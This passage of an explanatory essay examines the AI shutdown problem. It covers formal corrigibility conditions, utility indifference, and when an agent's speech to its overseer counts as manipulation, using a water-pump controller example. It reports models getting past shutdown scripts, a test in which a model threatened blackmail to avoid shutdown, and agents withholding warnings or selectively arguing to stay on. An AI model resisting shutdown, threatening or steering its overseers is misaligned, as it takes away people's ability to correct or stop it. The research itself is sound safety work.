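# Arguing Against Shutdown and Formal Shutdown Indifference

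## The shutdown button and the question of speech

An artificial agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. The shutdown problem, which remains open, is to design one that shuts down when people order it to, does nothing to prevent or provoke the order, and otherwise does its work well. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the problem the form that most later writers use. They represented the order as the press of a button, though they did not expect real systems to have one. The "shutdown button" stands for any means of ordering a shutdown, and the "overseer" is the person or group who decides whether to use it.

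An agent that can talk to its overseer can lower the chance of shutdown without touching any hardware, by giving reasons to leave it running. Some of those reasons may be good, such as evidence that an alarm is false or that stopping halfway through a job would do more damage than finishing it. The goal in formal work on the problem is shutdown indifference, meaning that the agent has no incentive to make the button press more or less likely. Whether such an agent may still object to its shutdown, or even warn its overseer, depends on what that condition rules out.

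### Why almost any goal favours staying on

An agent whose only task is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way to the kitchen, so a plan on which it stays on scores better than one on which it doesn't. This is true even if nobody has built in a fear of death. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning could apply to most other goals.

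Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, uses words such as "wants" and "knows" to mean that an agent acts as if it wanted and knew things. He contrasts MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that has no means of interfering with its operators, with agents that have web access, robot limbs and text channels to people. These agents could disable an off-switch, copy themselves to new servers or block access to their power source. They could also make promises or threats using only the text channel. He proves that, under some innocuous-seeming conditions, more patient agents, which give more weight to later outcomes, will give up more now to prevent or cause a later press of the shutdown button.

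The same reasoning applies to attempts to change the agent's goal. Suppose an agent maximises one objective and then learns that its programmers meant to give it another. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent judges the correction by its existing objective and so sees it as a loss. It therefore has reason to hide the mismatch from the programmers.

The step from "staying on would help" to "the agent will try to stay on" needs more support than it usually gets. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, so an action that serves one goal may not be best overall. He is also cautious about the experiments. In the most thorough one he reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would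 trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, got past the script in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by spelling out how to comply. Some models do resist shutdown, but how often they do varies considerably with the wording of the instructions, and little was at stake in the task. Thorstad's argument gives reason to think that any given system is less likely to resist. It has less bearing on the case the formal work considers, in which the agent's objective is simple or wrong.

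Engineers have to plan for that case because they are unlikely to get an objective right on the first attempt. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes even the optimistic scenario as one in which developers improve an AI's preferences step by step. They can only do this if the AI lets them.

One could add penalties to the agent's objective for deceiving the programmers and for blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues think this is generally unsatisfactory because the agent would still gain from staying on, so it would have reason to look for ways of changing the programmers' beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They would prefer a design that removes the incentive to look for such loopholes.

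### Five formal conditions and four informal ones

The model in *Corrigibility* has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent, having observed which, acts again. The programmers supply two objectives. One is the agent's normal utility, a first and possibly flawed attempt at what they want, and the other rewards shutting down. The puzzle is to combine them into a single objective that meets five conditions. In plain words:

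1. Once someone has pressed the button, the objective rewards shutting down.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to get it pressed by other means.
4. It rewards building further agents, or successors, only so far as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects the agent pursues its normal utility.

The third condition guards against an objective that rewards shutdown too highly. An agent with such an objective that cannot reach its own button might do harm so that its frightened programmers press it. Thorstad leaves this condition out of his version of the problem because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. For example, an agent that finds a dangerous fault in its own plan and reports it causes the button to be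 pressed. Soares and colleagues knew of no objective that met all five conditions.

Before the formal list, the same paper describes more informally what it calls a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction. Such an agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least tells the programmers that they are broken. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

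Two of these criteria are in tension when the agent's words affect the decision about shutdown. An agent that finds its shutdown button broken is supposed to tell the programmers, and its message will influence what they do next. They may trust the agent more for reporting the fault and let it keep running, or they may become alarmed and cut the power. An agent that can foresee either reaction can foresee that its report will change the odds of its own shutdown, and the paper gives no rule for when a true and useful message with that consequence becomes manipulation.

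The authors touch on the difficulty in one of their proofs, where they need an example of a "manipulative action". They choose one that lowers the agent's normal utility and also lowers the chance that the button will be pressed. They then note that some actions of this form are innocent. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make sure that a new subagent obeys shutdown commands, and this might help convince the programmers that the agent is safe. The five formal conditions mention neither deception nor notification.

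Other early wording is no more precise. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, an entry for the reference site Arbital, wants an AI that "does not object to the existence of this button". An agent could accept the button's existence and still dispute a particular use of it. Later in the entry, he instead asks for an agent that "experiences no incentive" to cause or prevent the press, which is a different demand.

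### Kinds of speech

For example, an AI system controls a city's water pumps and has a plan for the coming night. An alarm goes off, and the overseer, an engineer on duty, considers shutting the system down. The system can stay silent or send a message, and messages differ in how they depend on the facts.

| Kind of speech | Message at the pump station | Relation to the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The result of the controller's check on its own plan, good or bad | Changes with the facts |
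| Warning | A main will burst if the plan runs, or a hospital's tank will empty if the pumps stop | Goes out only when the danger exists |
| Advocacy | The best available case for leaving the pumps on | Same case whatever the check found |
| Plea | A request to stay on, with no claim about the pumps | Independent of the facts |
| Threat | Notice that the controller will close the hospital's valve if the overseer presses the button | Announces a harm that the controller itself would cause |
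| Lie | An all-clear for a plan that failed its check | Contradicts the facts |

A warning reports a danger, which can come from pressing the button or from not pressing it. The message about the hospital's tank makes a press less likely, but an overseer would still want to have it. It also sounds much like the threat below it, since in both, the overseer learns that pressing the button will leave the hospital dry. In the threat, however, the controller itself would close the valve.

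A true message can still be harmful. In an experiment that Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair, which was real within the story, unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Advocacy can also consist entirely of true sentences and still be slanted by what the speaker leaves out.

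Silence is also a concern. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) identifies withheld information, along with threats and deception, as the primary manipulation concern for powerful agents facing shutdown. A controller that finds a fault and doesn't report it influences the decision about as much as one that does.

### The pump controller's choice

In a numerical example of the incentive, the controller's plan is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Running the plan is worth 10 to the controller if it is sound and 6 if it is flawed, and shutdown is worth 0. The flawed plan still scores well because it delivers most of the water, and the normal utility counts water delivered but gives little weight to strain on old pipes. The controller commits to one way of speaking before it checks the plan. Speaking takes a little effort away from the pumps, which lowers the value of running by 0.1.

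If the controller stays silent, the overseer can rely only on the alarm and presses the button half the time, whether the plan is sound or flawed. If the controller reports accurately, the overseer presses exactly when the plan is flawed. If the controller argues against shutdown, the overseer presses one time in five, whether the plan is sound or flawed.

| Choice | Press if sound | Press if flawed | Press overall | Expected value to the controller |
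|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |
| Report | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.5 × (10 − 0.1) = 4.95 |
| Advocacy | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8 × (8 − 0.1) = 6.32 |

The 8 in the first and last rows is the average of 10 and 6. An ordinary maximiser of expected value chooses advocacy, because it saves most runs of both sorts. It prefers reporting to silence, because a report saves the valuable runs from a needless shutdown. Advocacy is the worst option for the overseer, since a flawed plan goes ahead on 40 per cent of all nights, against 25 per cent under silence and none under honest reporting.

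The controller would go on choosing advocacy over silence until arguing reduced its running value by 3 points instead of 0.1. The value of shutdown matters more. Soares and colleagues prove that whenever an action lowers the chance of a press but loses some value, there is a value of shutdown below which the agent takes that action. With the pump figures, advocacy beats silence as long as shutdown is worth less than about 7.7 to the controller, and beats reporting up to about 4.6. If shutdown is worth too much, the controller has an incentive to cause a press, which is why Soares and colleagues propose adjusting the value the agent receives on shutdown to match what it would otherwise have expected.

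If the controller could check the plan before choosing what to say, it would report that the plan was sound if it was (9.9, against 7.92 for advocacy and 5 for silence), and argue if the plan was flawed (4.72, against 3 for silence and 0 for a report). An overseer who noticed this pattern would start to treat argument as a sign that the plan was flawed, and the one-in-five figure would no longer hold.

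### Incentive, effect and intent

The requirement that the controller "not push the probability" of a press means different things depending on whether it applies to the effect of the controller's message, the controller's incentive, or the controller's intent.

An accurate report doesn't affect the overall chance of a press, which is 50 per cent with or without it, so it passes on this measure and advocacy fails. But this result depends on half the plans being flawed. If only one in ten were flawed, the overseer would press on one night in ten after an accurate report and on one in five after advocacy, so the report would change the probability more than advocacy would. A reader commenting on an online version of Thornley's paper raised a broader objection along these lines. A competent agent lowers the chance of shutdown just by doing its job well, so an agent required to keep that chance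 constant might stir up fears about AI to offset its own good work.

Thornley agreed that the chance need not stay constant in all situations. His requirement applies in what he calls shutdown-influencing states, where the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and where its choice changes only the probability of a press, not what happens after a press or without one. He wants the agent to have no preference among the three options in these states. Advocacy at the pump station nearly fits this description because, apart from the 0.1, it changes how often the plan runs but not the mix of sound and flawed runs. A report does not fit, because every plan that runs after a report is sound.

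An incentive is what the agent's objective rewards. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive on a variable as follows. Suppose the agent still makes its best decision, but the variable takes the value it would have had under some other decision. If this changes the expected score for every optimal policy, the agent has the incentive. The pump controller's best decision is advocacy, worth 6.32. If the overseer pressed at the rate that silence would have produced, with everything else unchanged, the expected score would drop to 0.5 × 7.9 = 3.95, so the controller has an instrumental control incentive on the pressing rate.

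The definition leaves out side effects. If a controller is scored only on the accuracy of its reports, its report could determine whether the overseer presses the button, but the controller would have no incentive to influence the button because pressing it doesn't affect the score. A system may also have an incentive and not act on it, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes. The paper treats incentives and intent as separate axes of manipulation, alongside covertness and harm.

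An agent intends the outcomes it acts in order to bring about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a test for this: an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. He would no longer want the fire if he were guaranteed the money, so he intended the payout. He would want it as much as before if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect. Agents can also intend the means to their ends. The paper's coffee-fetching robot intends to resist being switched off because it can't get the coffee otherwise.

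The pump controller's advocacy fails this test. If silence were guaranteed to bring the same low rate of pressing, silence would be worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 and the controller would not argue. It argued to keep the overseer from pressing the button. A controller built to answer the overseer's questions truthfully would give its answer with or without that guarantee, even if the answer happened to stop a press. The two controllers could therefore send the overseer the same words with the same result, but only the first would have intended that result.

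Carey and Everitt observe that the literature mixes these standards. The informal criterion that an agent must not "attempt" to manipulate its programmers concerns intent, while the five formal conditions concern incentives. Their own definition is based on the agent's behaviour and its consequences, partly because an outsider can test behaviour without access to the agent's internals. The same agent can fare very differently under these standards. The accuracy-scored controller meets the second and third formal conditions because it has nothing to gain or lose from the button, yet any report it sends may determine whether the overseer presses it.

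## The view that any argument against shutdown is a breach

On the strictest view, the controller commits a breach if it sends any message that makes the engineer less likely to press the button, even if its case for leaving the pumps on is true, and whatever its reason for making it. Soares and colleagues do not state the rule this flatly, but their proofs and their objection to half-measures are the best support for it. The scoring in at least one recent test of AI systems also comes close to this rule.

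### Paying to change the odds

The "manipulative action" in their proofs involves some loss to the agent, compared with a default action, and makes a press of the button less likely. Their examples are deceiving the programmers and physically blocking the button. But the model includes only the probability of a press for each action, not how the action changes that probability, so it represents a sound argument in the same way as a lie or a blocked button.

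Advocacy at the pump station fits this definition, with silence as the default. The threshold of about 7.7 in the earlier example follows from Theorem 1 of Soares and colleagues, which compares what such an action loses with what it gains. Advocacy loses 0.1 on the half of nights when the plan would have run anyway, an expected loss of 0.05. It gains 7.9 minus the value of shutdown on the extra 30 per cent of nights when the plan now runs instead of stopping. The two balance at a shutdown value of about 7.73. The less an action subtracts from the value of running, the closer its threshold is to that full value, so if advocacy subtracted nothing, it would be worthwhile at any shutdown value below 8.

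Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, an action that carries a utility penalty and makes a press more likely. It shows that the agent takes the action once it values shutdown enough. Suppose the controller can send an exaggerated account of a fault, again with a penalty of 0.1, after which the engineer presses four times in five. The controller sends it once the utility of shutdown exceeds about 8.07.

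| Value of shutdown | Silence | Arguing against shutdown | False alarm | Best for the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6.32 | 1.58 | Arguing |
| 7 | 7.5 | 7.72 | 7.18 | Arguing |
| 8 | 8 | 7.92 | 7.98 | Silence |
| 9 | 8.5 | 8.12 | 8.78 | False alarm |

Of these three options, silence is best only when shutdown is worth between 7.73 and 8.07. Soares and colleagues note that a rough match between the two values may be enough when manipulation takes a lot of effort, but that the match must be closer when it takes less. Talking usually takes little effort, so the match would usually have to be close.

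The two values are also hard to keep equal. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies says that rescaling them can work for a single moment, but a setback lowers the value the agent expects from continuing and makes shutdown more attractive. Suppose the designers fix the value of shutdown at 8. If the controller then finds that its plan is flawed, running is worth only 6 and it gains from having the button pressed. If it finds that the plan is sound, running is worth 10 and it gains from preventing a press. Utility indifference, the design that Soares and colleagues examine next, recalculates the value of shutdown to keep the two equal.

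The best argument for the strict view is that designers are unlikely to set the value of shutdown exactly right, so most agents of this type will lean toward or against shutdown. An agent that spends effort arguing to stay on shows that it leans against it, possibly because of the flaw in its objective that the button is meant to address.

### Why a penalty for deception is not enough

A milder policy would let the agent speak but penalise it for deceiving anyone. The pump station example shows why Soares and colleagues expect an agent to get around such a penalty. If the designers penalise false statements, the controller can make its case with true ones. If they also penalise it for leaving out test results, it can include every result and put the worrying one on page forty. If they add a rule about page order, it can send the report at the end of a night shift, when the engineer will read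 it less closely.

Soares and colleagues also object to running the search at all, because they think code that looks for ways around its designers is dangerous even if the designers expect it to find nothing. They compare penalties to stopping a toaster from burning bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* turns this into a general design principle that a system should search a domain only if it is aligned well enough there that its designers don't mind what it finds. Under this principle, making a harmful search come back empty is only a fallback.

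Composing an argument against shutdown is a search of this kind, because the system looks for sentences that will keep the engineer from pressing the button. On the strict view, the argument is a breach even if those sentences are true.

However, this reasoning is a poor basis for a simple ban on arguments. A ban on an agent that still gains from staying on is one more penalty, and the agent would have the same reason to look for ways around it. The controller could try to avoid shutdown without arguing, by repairing the leaks that the engineer can see before the main that is about to burst. Soares and colleagues' reasoning supports removing the gain from staying on. An agent with nothing to gain wouldn't argue in order to survive, though it might still have other reasons to speak.

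### Steering with true statements

Another argument for the strict view is that it is hard to say which kinds of influence are acceptable. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) imagines a valet whose elderly billionaire employer asks for the family photo albums while deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The employer won't have time to look at everything, so the valet can favour one grandnephew by putting genuine but flattering pictures of him on top. A representative selection would be better, but the valet might know that the old man cares about flattery as well as kindness and hasn't admitted it, and then it isn't clear what the selection should represent.

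Armstrong thinks a machine could learn to avoid crude methods such as threats, tricks and slanted information. But if it could convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation, a list of forbidden methods would be pointless. He concludes that one has to judge the outcome by comparing what the person ends up believing with some idealised version of what they should believe.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that he could ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it answers that it wants to change his mind about something, he can tell it to stop. An AI that lied about this would be committing a more blatant offence, which further questions might expose. Armstrong wasn't convinced, because truthful answers can easily mislead people. The valet could truthfully say that he was trying to help his employer write the will.

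Another commenter, Wei Dai, described a harder case. The AI is entirely honest, says it wants to discuss a question and offers arguments on both sides. Its judgement of which arguments matter is slightly off, and it presents them so clearly that they are very convincing. The user asks many questions, gets honest answers and ends up with a false belief. Wei Dai's example concerns moral values, but he adds that the same could happen with a belief about facts or a choice of action.

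Such a controller at the pump station would believe its own case for staying on, so it would pass a test of honesty and a test of intent that looked only for a wish to manipulate. The strict rule would still stop it, because the rule doesn't depend on how good the controller's judgement is. This is an advantage when the shutdown button exists because that judgement may be wrong.

### A strict rule in practice

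*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule close to the strict view. It inserts a shutdown request partway through a recording of an AI agent at work and tests what a model does next. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask the test software to check the request's digital signature. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance. A separate model labels the reasons the agent gives, but these labels don't change the score. In one case, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was marked as failing after it confirmed that the request was genuine and then asked to postpone, explaining that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

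Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8 per cent on a set of software bugs, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers. In most non-compliant responses on the first two sets, the models issued further task commands without openly postponing or refusing. In the developer sessions, 70.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses were open postponements or refusals. The rate counts both kinds of response equally, though an operator who receives a refusal at least knows that the agent hasn't stopped.

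The test begins after the operator has ordered the shutdown, which makes its strictness easier to defend. An agent that postpones shutdown at that point is overriding a decision, whereas an engineer who hears an objection before deciding can still press the button. Someone who welcomes objections before the order could therefore agree with every score the test assigns.

Even this test allows one kind of speech, since an agent can ask for a signature check without penalty. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature system, non-compliance rose for every model on at least one of the two benchmarks they reran. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went from 0 to 23 per cent on the command-line tasks. They also hid fake shutdown requests, which the agents should have ignored, in files that the agents read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, and Fable 5 stopped for one. An agent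 that may never question an order will also obey fake ones, so a workable strict rule has to let it ask who sent the order.

### True warnings

Soares and colleagues concede that their definition is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. It includes some innocent acts, such as their example of extra work on an obedient subagent. It also misses manipulation that is worth no less than the default action, because it covers only actions worth less. These flaws didn't affect their proofs, which needed only one manipulative action that fits the definition, but they would cause trouble if the definition were used to decide which speech to forbid.

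For example, suppose the controller checks its plan and finds it sound. Telling the engineer this lowers the value of running from 10 to 9.9 and the chance of a button press from 50 per cent to zero, so the message meets both parts of the definition. A true warning that a hospital's tank will empty if the pumps stop also meets both parts, and the engineer would want both messages.

In the earlier example, enforced silence lets fewer flawed plans run than advocacy does, but it stops more sound ones. Either way, the engineer makes the wrong decision on half of all nights, because neither silence nor advocacy carries any information about the plan. Honest reports would prevent both kinds of mistake.

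A defender of the strict view could accept this trade. If a flawed run does far more damage than a needless stop, it is worth accepting more needless stops to prevent some flawed runs. This defence is strongest when shutdown does little harm and is easy to reverse, and it fails in the hospital case.

This view also leaves more to the overseer's unaided judgement. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that leaving shutdown to people works only if they can judge when it is needed and then act on that judgement. He doubts we can assume either, since people may have trouble assessing the system and may not want to give up its benefits. A ban on the agent's arguments helps with people's reluctance, because the agent can't supply excuses to carry on, but it makes the system harder to assess if it also covers the agent's reports.

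Silence also conflicts with the informal criterion about reporting broken safety measures. A strict rule needs an exception for such reports and a test to distinguish them from other messages that reassure the overseer.

Designers could reduce the need for warnings by writing precautions into the shutdown procedure. The controller might open a bypass to the hospital before it stops the pumps, whether or not the engineer knew about the tank. Soares and colleagues show how hard this is to specify. An agent partway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped its heavy machinery immediately, but if it had to dismantle everything first, parts of it would need to stay active for hours or days. A written procedure also covers only the hazards its designers foresaw, and a warning would be most useful for the ones they didn't.

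### Arguing for shutdown

The five conditions also forbid the agent from causing the shutdown button to be pressed, so a fully strict rule bans arguments for shutdown as well. The controller could then report neither that a plan is sound nor that it is flawed. The ban on causing a press guards against staged accidents, but an honest fault report can also lead to a press, and the engineer wants that report.

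Thorstad leaves out this half of the requirement and narrows the other half. In his version, the agent has to obey a shutdown request, and refrain from preventing one, only in specified circumstances. For arguments about existential risk, these are circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In those circumstances, the agent may ask to be stopped and may say why.

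The limit on circumstances affects what the controller may say as much as the missing ban does. No existential catastrophe threatens on an ordinary night at the pump station, so the catastrophic version of the requirement lets the controller argue for staying on. But an agent with a bad objective or bad beliefs may not recognise the nights when it should keep quiet. Thorstad answers that a request to shut down is itself evidence of danger, and that an agent that takes account of it will often come to prefer shutdown. This helps once the engineer has asked, but it helps less if the engineer is still deciding when the controller makes a confident case for staying on.

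Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go much further and propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get useful work out of such an agent, its designers block shutdown until it has finished its tasks. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe that the agent can open only by breaking its codes. If the agent learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, and the designers learn that it had acquired a dangerous skill.

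Such an agent has reason to argue for its own shutdown and none to argue against it. If the pump controller were built this way, it would report a fault on sound nights and flawed nights alike, so the engineer would learn nothing from the report. It might also cause a real fault. Goldstein and Robinson accept that their agents could misbehave to get people to turn them off, and give the example of an image generator that produces disturbing pictures. They propose a "slow shutdown" for such cases, which cuts the agent's computing power until it is almost off and too weak to go on manipulating anyone. Misbehaviour would then be a worse route to shutdown than doing the work. They think the remaining problem calls for better barriers, and that it mainly reduces the agents' usefulness rather than their safety. That is plausible for an image generator, where the first failure does little harm and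 the designers can try again, but less so for a waterworks, where the first failure could cut off a hospital's water.

Conitzer's version makes shutdown the primary goal and useful work the secondary one, and it deals with persuasion more directly. He would place the agent in a weak inner enclosure, with an off-switch just outside it, and surround both with a much stronger enclosure. Text messages to people pass through both barriers, so an agent might talk someone into helping it escape. He would therefore make skill at manipulation one of the ways out of the inner enclosure. Designers could set puzzles about other people's beliefs that are easier than manipulating a real person, and solving them would give the agent access to the switch. They could also set up a web page that ends the agent's run as soon as anyone visits it, since an agent able to manipulate people could presumably get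 someone to click a link. The agents that kept running would then be those too weak to persuade people of much. Conitzer admits that designers may misjudge the level of skill at which an agent can manipulate people.

A shutdown-seeking agent may also resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, as Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. If an engineer wanted to change the controller's objective, the controller could argue against the change, which is the kind of advocacy the design was supposed to prevent.

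## Utility indifference, where the agent gains nothing by arguing

If the agent receives a fixed amount of utility for shutting down, that amount becomes wrong as soon as the agent's prospects change. Under utility indifference, a technique of Stuart Armstrong's that Soares and colleagues adapted to their three-step model, the agent recalculates the amount for each action it considers. It then expects the same utility whether or not the engineer presses the button, so it has no obvious reason to talk the engineer out of pressing it.

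### The correction term

As long as nobody presses the button, the agent pursues its normal utility. After a press, it gets the utility of shutting down plus a correction term, f(a), which depends on the action a that it took before the press:

f(a) = E[normal utility | no press; a] − E[shutdown utility | press; a]

Here E[...] means an expected value, and the vertical bar means "given that". The first half adds the value the agent would have expected if the engineer had left the button alone, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second half subtracts the value it expects from the shutdown itself, so it has no reason to cause a shutdown.

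At the pump station, shutdown is worth 0 to the controller. If the controller stays silent, sound plans worth 10 and flawed plans worth 6 run equally often, so nights when the shutdown button isn't pressed are worth 8 on average. The correction for silence is therefore 8, and the controller also gets 8 on nights when the button is pressed. If the designers had valued shutdown at 3, the correction would be 5 and the total would still be 8.

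Soares and colleagues prove the general result in Theorem 4. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects the normal utility given no press. If somebody does, it expects the shutdown utility plus f(a). The shutdown utility cancels against the second half of f(a), which leaves the normal utility given no press. Both cases are worth the same, so the probability of a press doesn't affect the action's value. The agent values each action by the normal utility it expects given no press, and it won't give up any of that utility merely to change the odds of a press.

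Before the shutdown button is pressed, such an agent chooses its actions exactly as a normal-utility maximiser would if it were certain that the button would not be pressed. After the press, f(a) is a constant it cannot change, so it acts only on the shutdown utility and would gain nothing by asking the engineer to reconsider.

| Choice, made before checking the plan | Plans that run | Value to an ordinary maximiser | Value under utility indifference |
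|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Half sound, half flawed | 4 | 8 |
| Report | All sound | 4.95 | 9.9 |
| Advocacy | Half sound, half flawed | 6.32 | 7.9 |

Advocacy is the best option for an ordinary maximiser but the worst for a controller with the correction term. It still raises the share of nights on which the plan runs from 50 to 80 per cent, but the controller no longer gains from that increase. Advocacy doesn't change the mix of sound and flawed plans among those that run, so its only effect on the controller's utility is to lower it by 0.1.

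Reporting does change which plans run. The engineer presses the button whenever the plan is flawed, so every plan that runs is sound and worth 10, minus the 0.1. Before it checks the plan, the controller would give up almost 2 points of running value to set up accurate reporting. So far the design seems to do everything the engineer could ask, since the controller volunteers the facts and doesn't argue.

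### Managing the news

The controller's reason for reporting is odd, however. Soares and colleagues illustrate it with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected normal utility given no press is then 10, so the correction term gives the agent 10 on tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

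They compare this with evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Because the arm is worth 10 no matter how rarely the coin lands heads, an agent of this kind might take wild gambles and have itself shut down unless it gets the best results.

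Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, reproduced the gambling in a simulation of an agent that runs a car factory. At one point the agent can take a gamble that doubles its output if it wins. If it loses, it makes no cars and an arm presses the stop button. With no correction term, the agent gambled only when its chance of winning was 70 per cent, the highest of the five chances tested. With the correction from Soares and colleagues, it gambled every time, even at 30 per cent.

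Reporting at the pump station has the same effect as the arm. The report doesn't make any plan sounder, but it leads the engineer to press on the flawed nights, which then drop out of the average. If the engineer ignored plain reports, the controller could get part of the same benefit by arguing to stay on during sound nights and keeping quiet on flawed ones. If arguing still cuts the chance of a press to one in five and the engineer doesn't notice the pattern, this strategy is worth about 8.4, which is more than silence. An indifferent agent may therefore still argue, but only selectively.

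This helps the engineer only because the engineer and the controller agree about which nights are bad. Suppose instead that the controller has two kinds of plan, equally likely. A gentle plan spares the pipes but delivers less water, which the controller rates at 6. A hard plan delivers more water, which it rates at 10, but may burst an old main. The normal utility gives little weight to the pipes, so the controller prefers the hard plans, which are the ones the engineer ought to stop.

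The controller can connect one of two gauges to the engineer's desk, which lowers its utility by 0.1. One gauge shows strain on the pipes, and the engineer would press the shutdown button whenever it read high. The other shows water pressure in the upper districts, and the engineer would press the button whenever it read low, suspecting a leak. Connecting the strain gauge is worth 5.9 to the controller, because only gentle plans would keep running. Connecting neither is worth 8, and connecting the pressure gauge is worth 9.9, because only hard plans would keep running. Both gauges are accurate, but the controller connects the pressure gauge because it will make the engineer stop the gentle plans, which are the safe ones.

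The same disagreement can again give the agent a reason to argue. Soares and colleagues point out that if people tend to shut the agent down after something it regards as very good news, it has an incentive to change that tendency. Suppose the engineer already distrusts heavy pumping and presses on every hard night and no gentle one. A silent controller then has a value of 6. If it could persuade the engineer to press on only one hard night in five, its value would rise to about 7.7. The gain comes from fewer presses on the nights the controller likes best, not from fewer presses as such.

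An agent that overvalues shutdown might also manage the news by doing harm to get the button pressed. A controller that couldn't persuade the engineer to press it on a low-rated night might close the hospital's valve.

### The warning that goes unsent

So far the controller has chosen how to speak before checking the plan. Suppose it checks first and finds a flaw. Any plan that runs now is flawed, and is worth 6 if the controller says nothing and 5.9 if it reports the flaw. The controller can no longer select better nights, so it says nothing to avoid losing 0.1.

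The indifferent controller also stays quiet when the check finds the plan sound, because silence is worth 10 and a report 9.9. The engineer hears nothing and needlessly presses the shutdown button on half of those nights. An ordinary maximiser would have reported the good news. The indifferent controller would withhold the report even if sending it were certain to keep the controller running, because the engineer's decision doesn't affect its score.

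A controller with this objective might therefore install an automatic link from its checking software to the engineer's desk, then decline to send the same information by hand an hour later. If the link drew even a little power that the pumps could use, the controller would disconnect it after seeing the result. Designers who wanted to rely on the reports would have to make the link permanent before the controller learned anything.

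The figure of 5.9 is also undefined if the engineer always presses after a report of a flaw. The plan then never runs after such a report, so the "normal utility given no press" is an average over no cases. The figure holds only if the engineer sometimes misses a report, even one in a thousand. Holtman ran into this problem in his simulation, where the agent could often predict a press with complete confidence. He had the program count the undefined values as zero, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary, and the agent went back to lobbying people to delay the press.

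The agent also gains nothing by warning about harm from the shutdown itself. Suppose that stopping the pumps will empty the hospital's tank, and that the designers have written this into the shutdown utility as a loss of 50. A warning would give the engineer time to send a water truck. But the correction term makes up for whatever the agent expects to lose on shutdown, so the controller gets 8 if it says nothing and 7.9 if it sends the warning. Soares and colleagues prove the general result as Theorem 6, using the example of an agent that writes the control software for construction machinery. The agent won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey a stop command, however low the shutdown utility is if the machinery keeps going.

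### Causal indifference

Soares and colleagues suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news. In causal indifference, the agent plans as if something outside its control determined whether the button is pressed. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, describes this with a three-sided die. On one side, which comes up very rarely, a hidden mechanism jams the button so that nobody can press it. On another, equally rare, the mechanism presses the button. Otherwise the button works as usual. The objective counts only the two rare cases, using normal utility when the button is jammed and shutdown utility when the mechanism presses it. Nothing the agent says to the engineer can change whether either case occurs.

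Carey and Everitt write the same idea as the sum of the normal utility the agent would expect if an outside intervention set the human's instruction to "continue" and the shutdown utility it would expect if the intervention set it to "shut down". This makes causal indifference a path-specific objective, meaning it ignores an action's effects along a chosen causal route, here the one through the human's instruction.

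An intervention unrelated to the state of the plan can't filter out the nights when the plan is flawed. Running the plan is therefore worth 8 on average whatever the controller has said, minus the value lost by saying it.

| Choice | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Before the check: silence | 8 | 8 |
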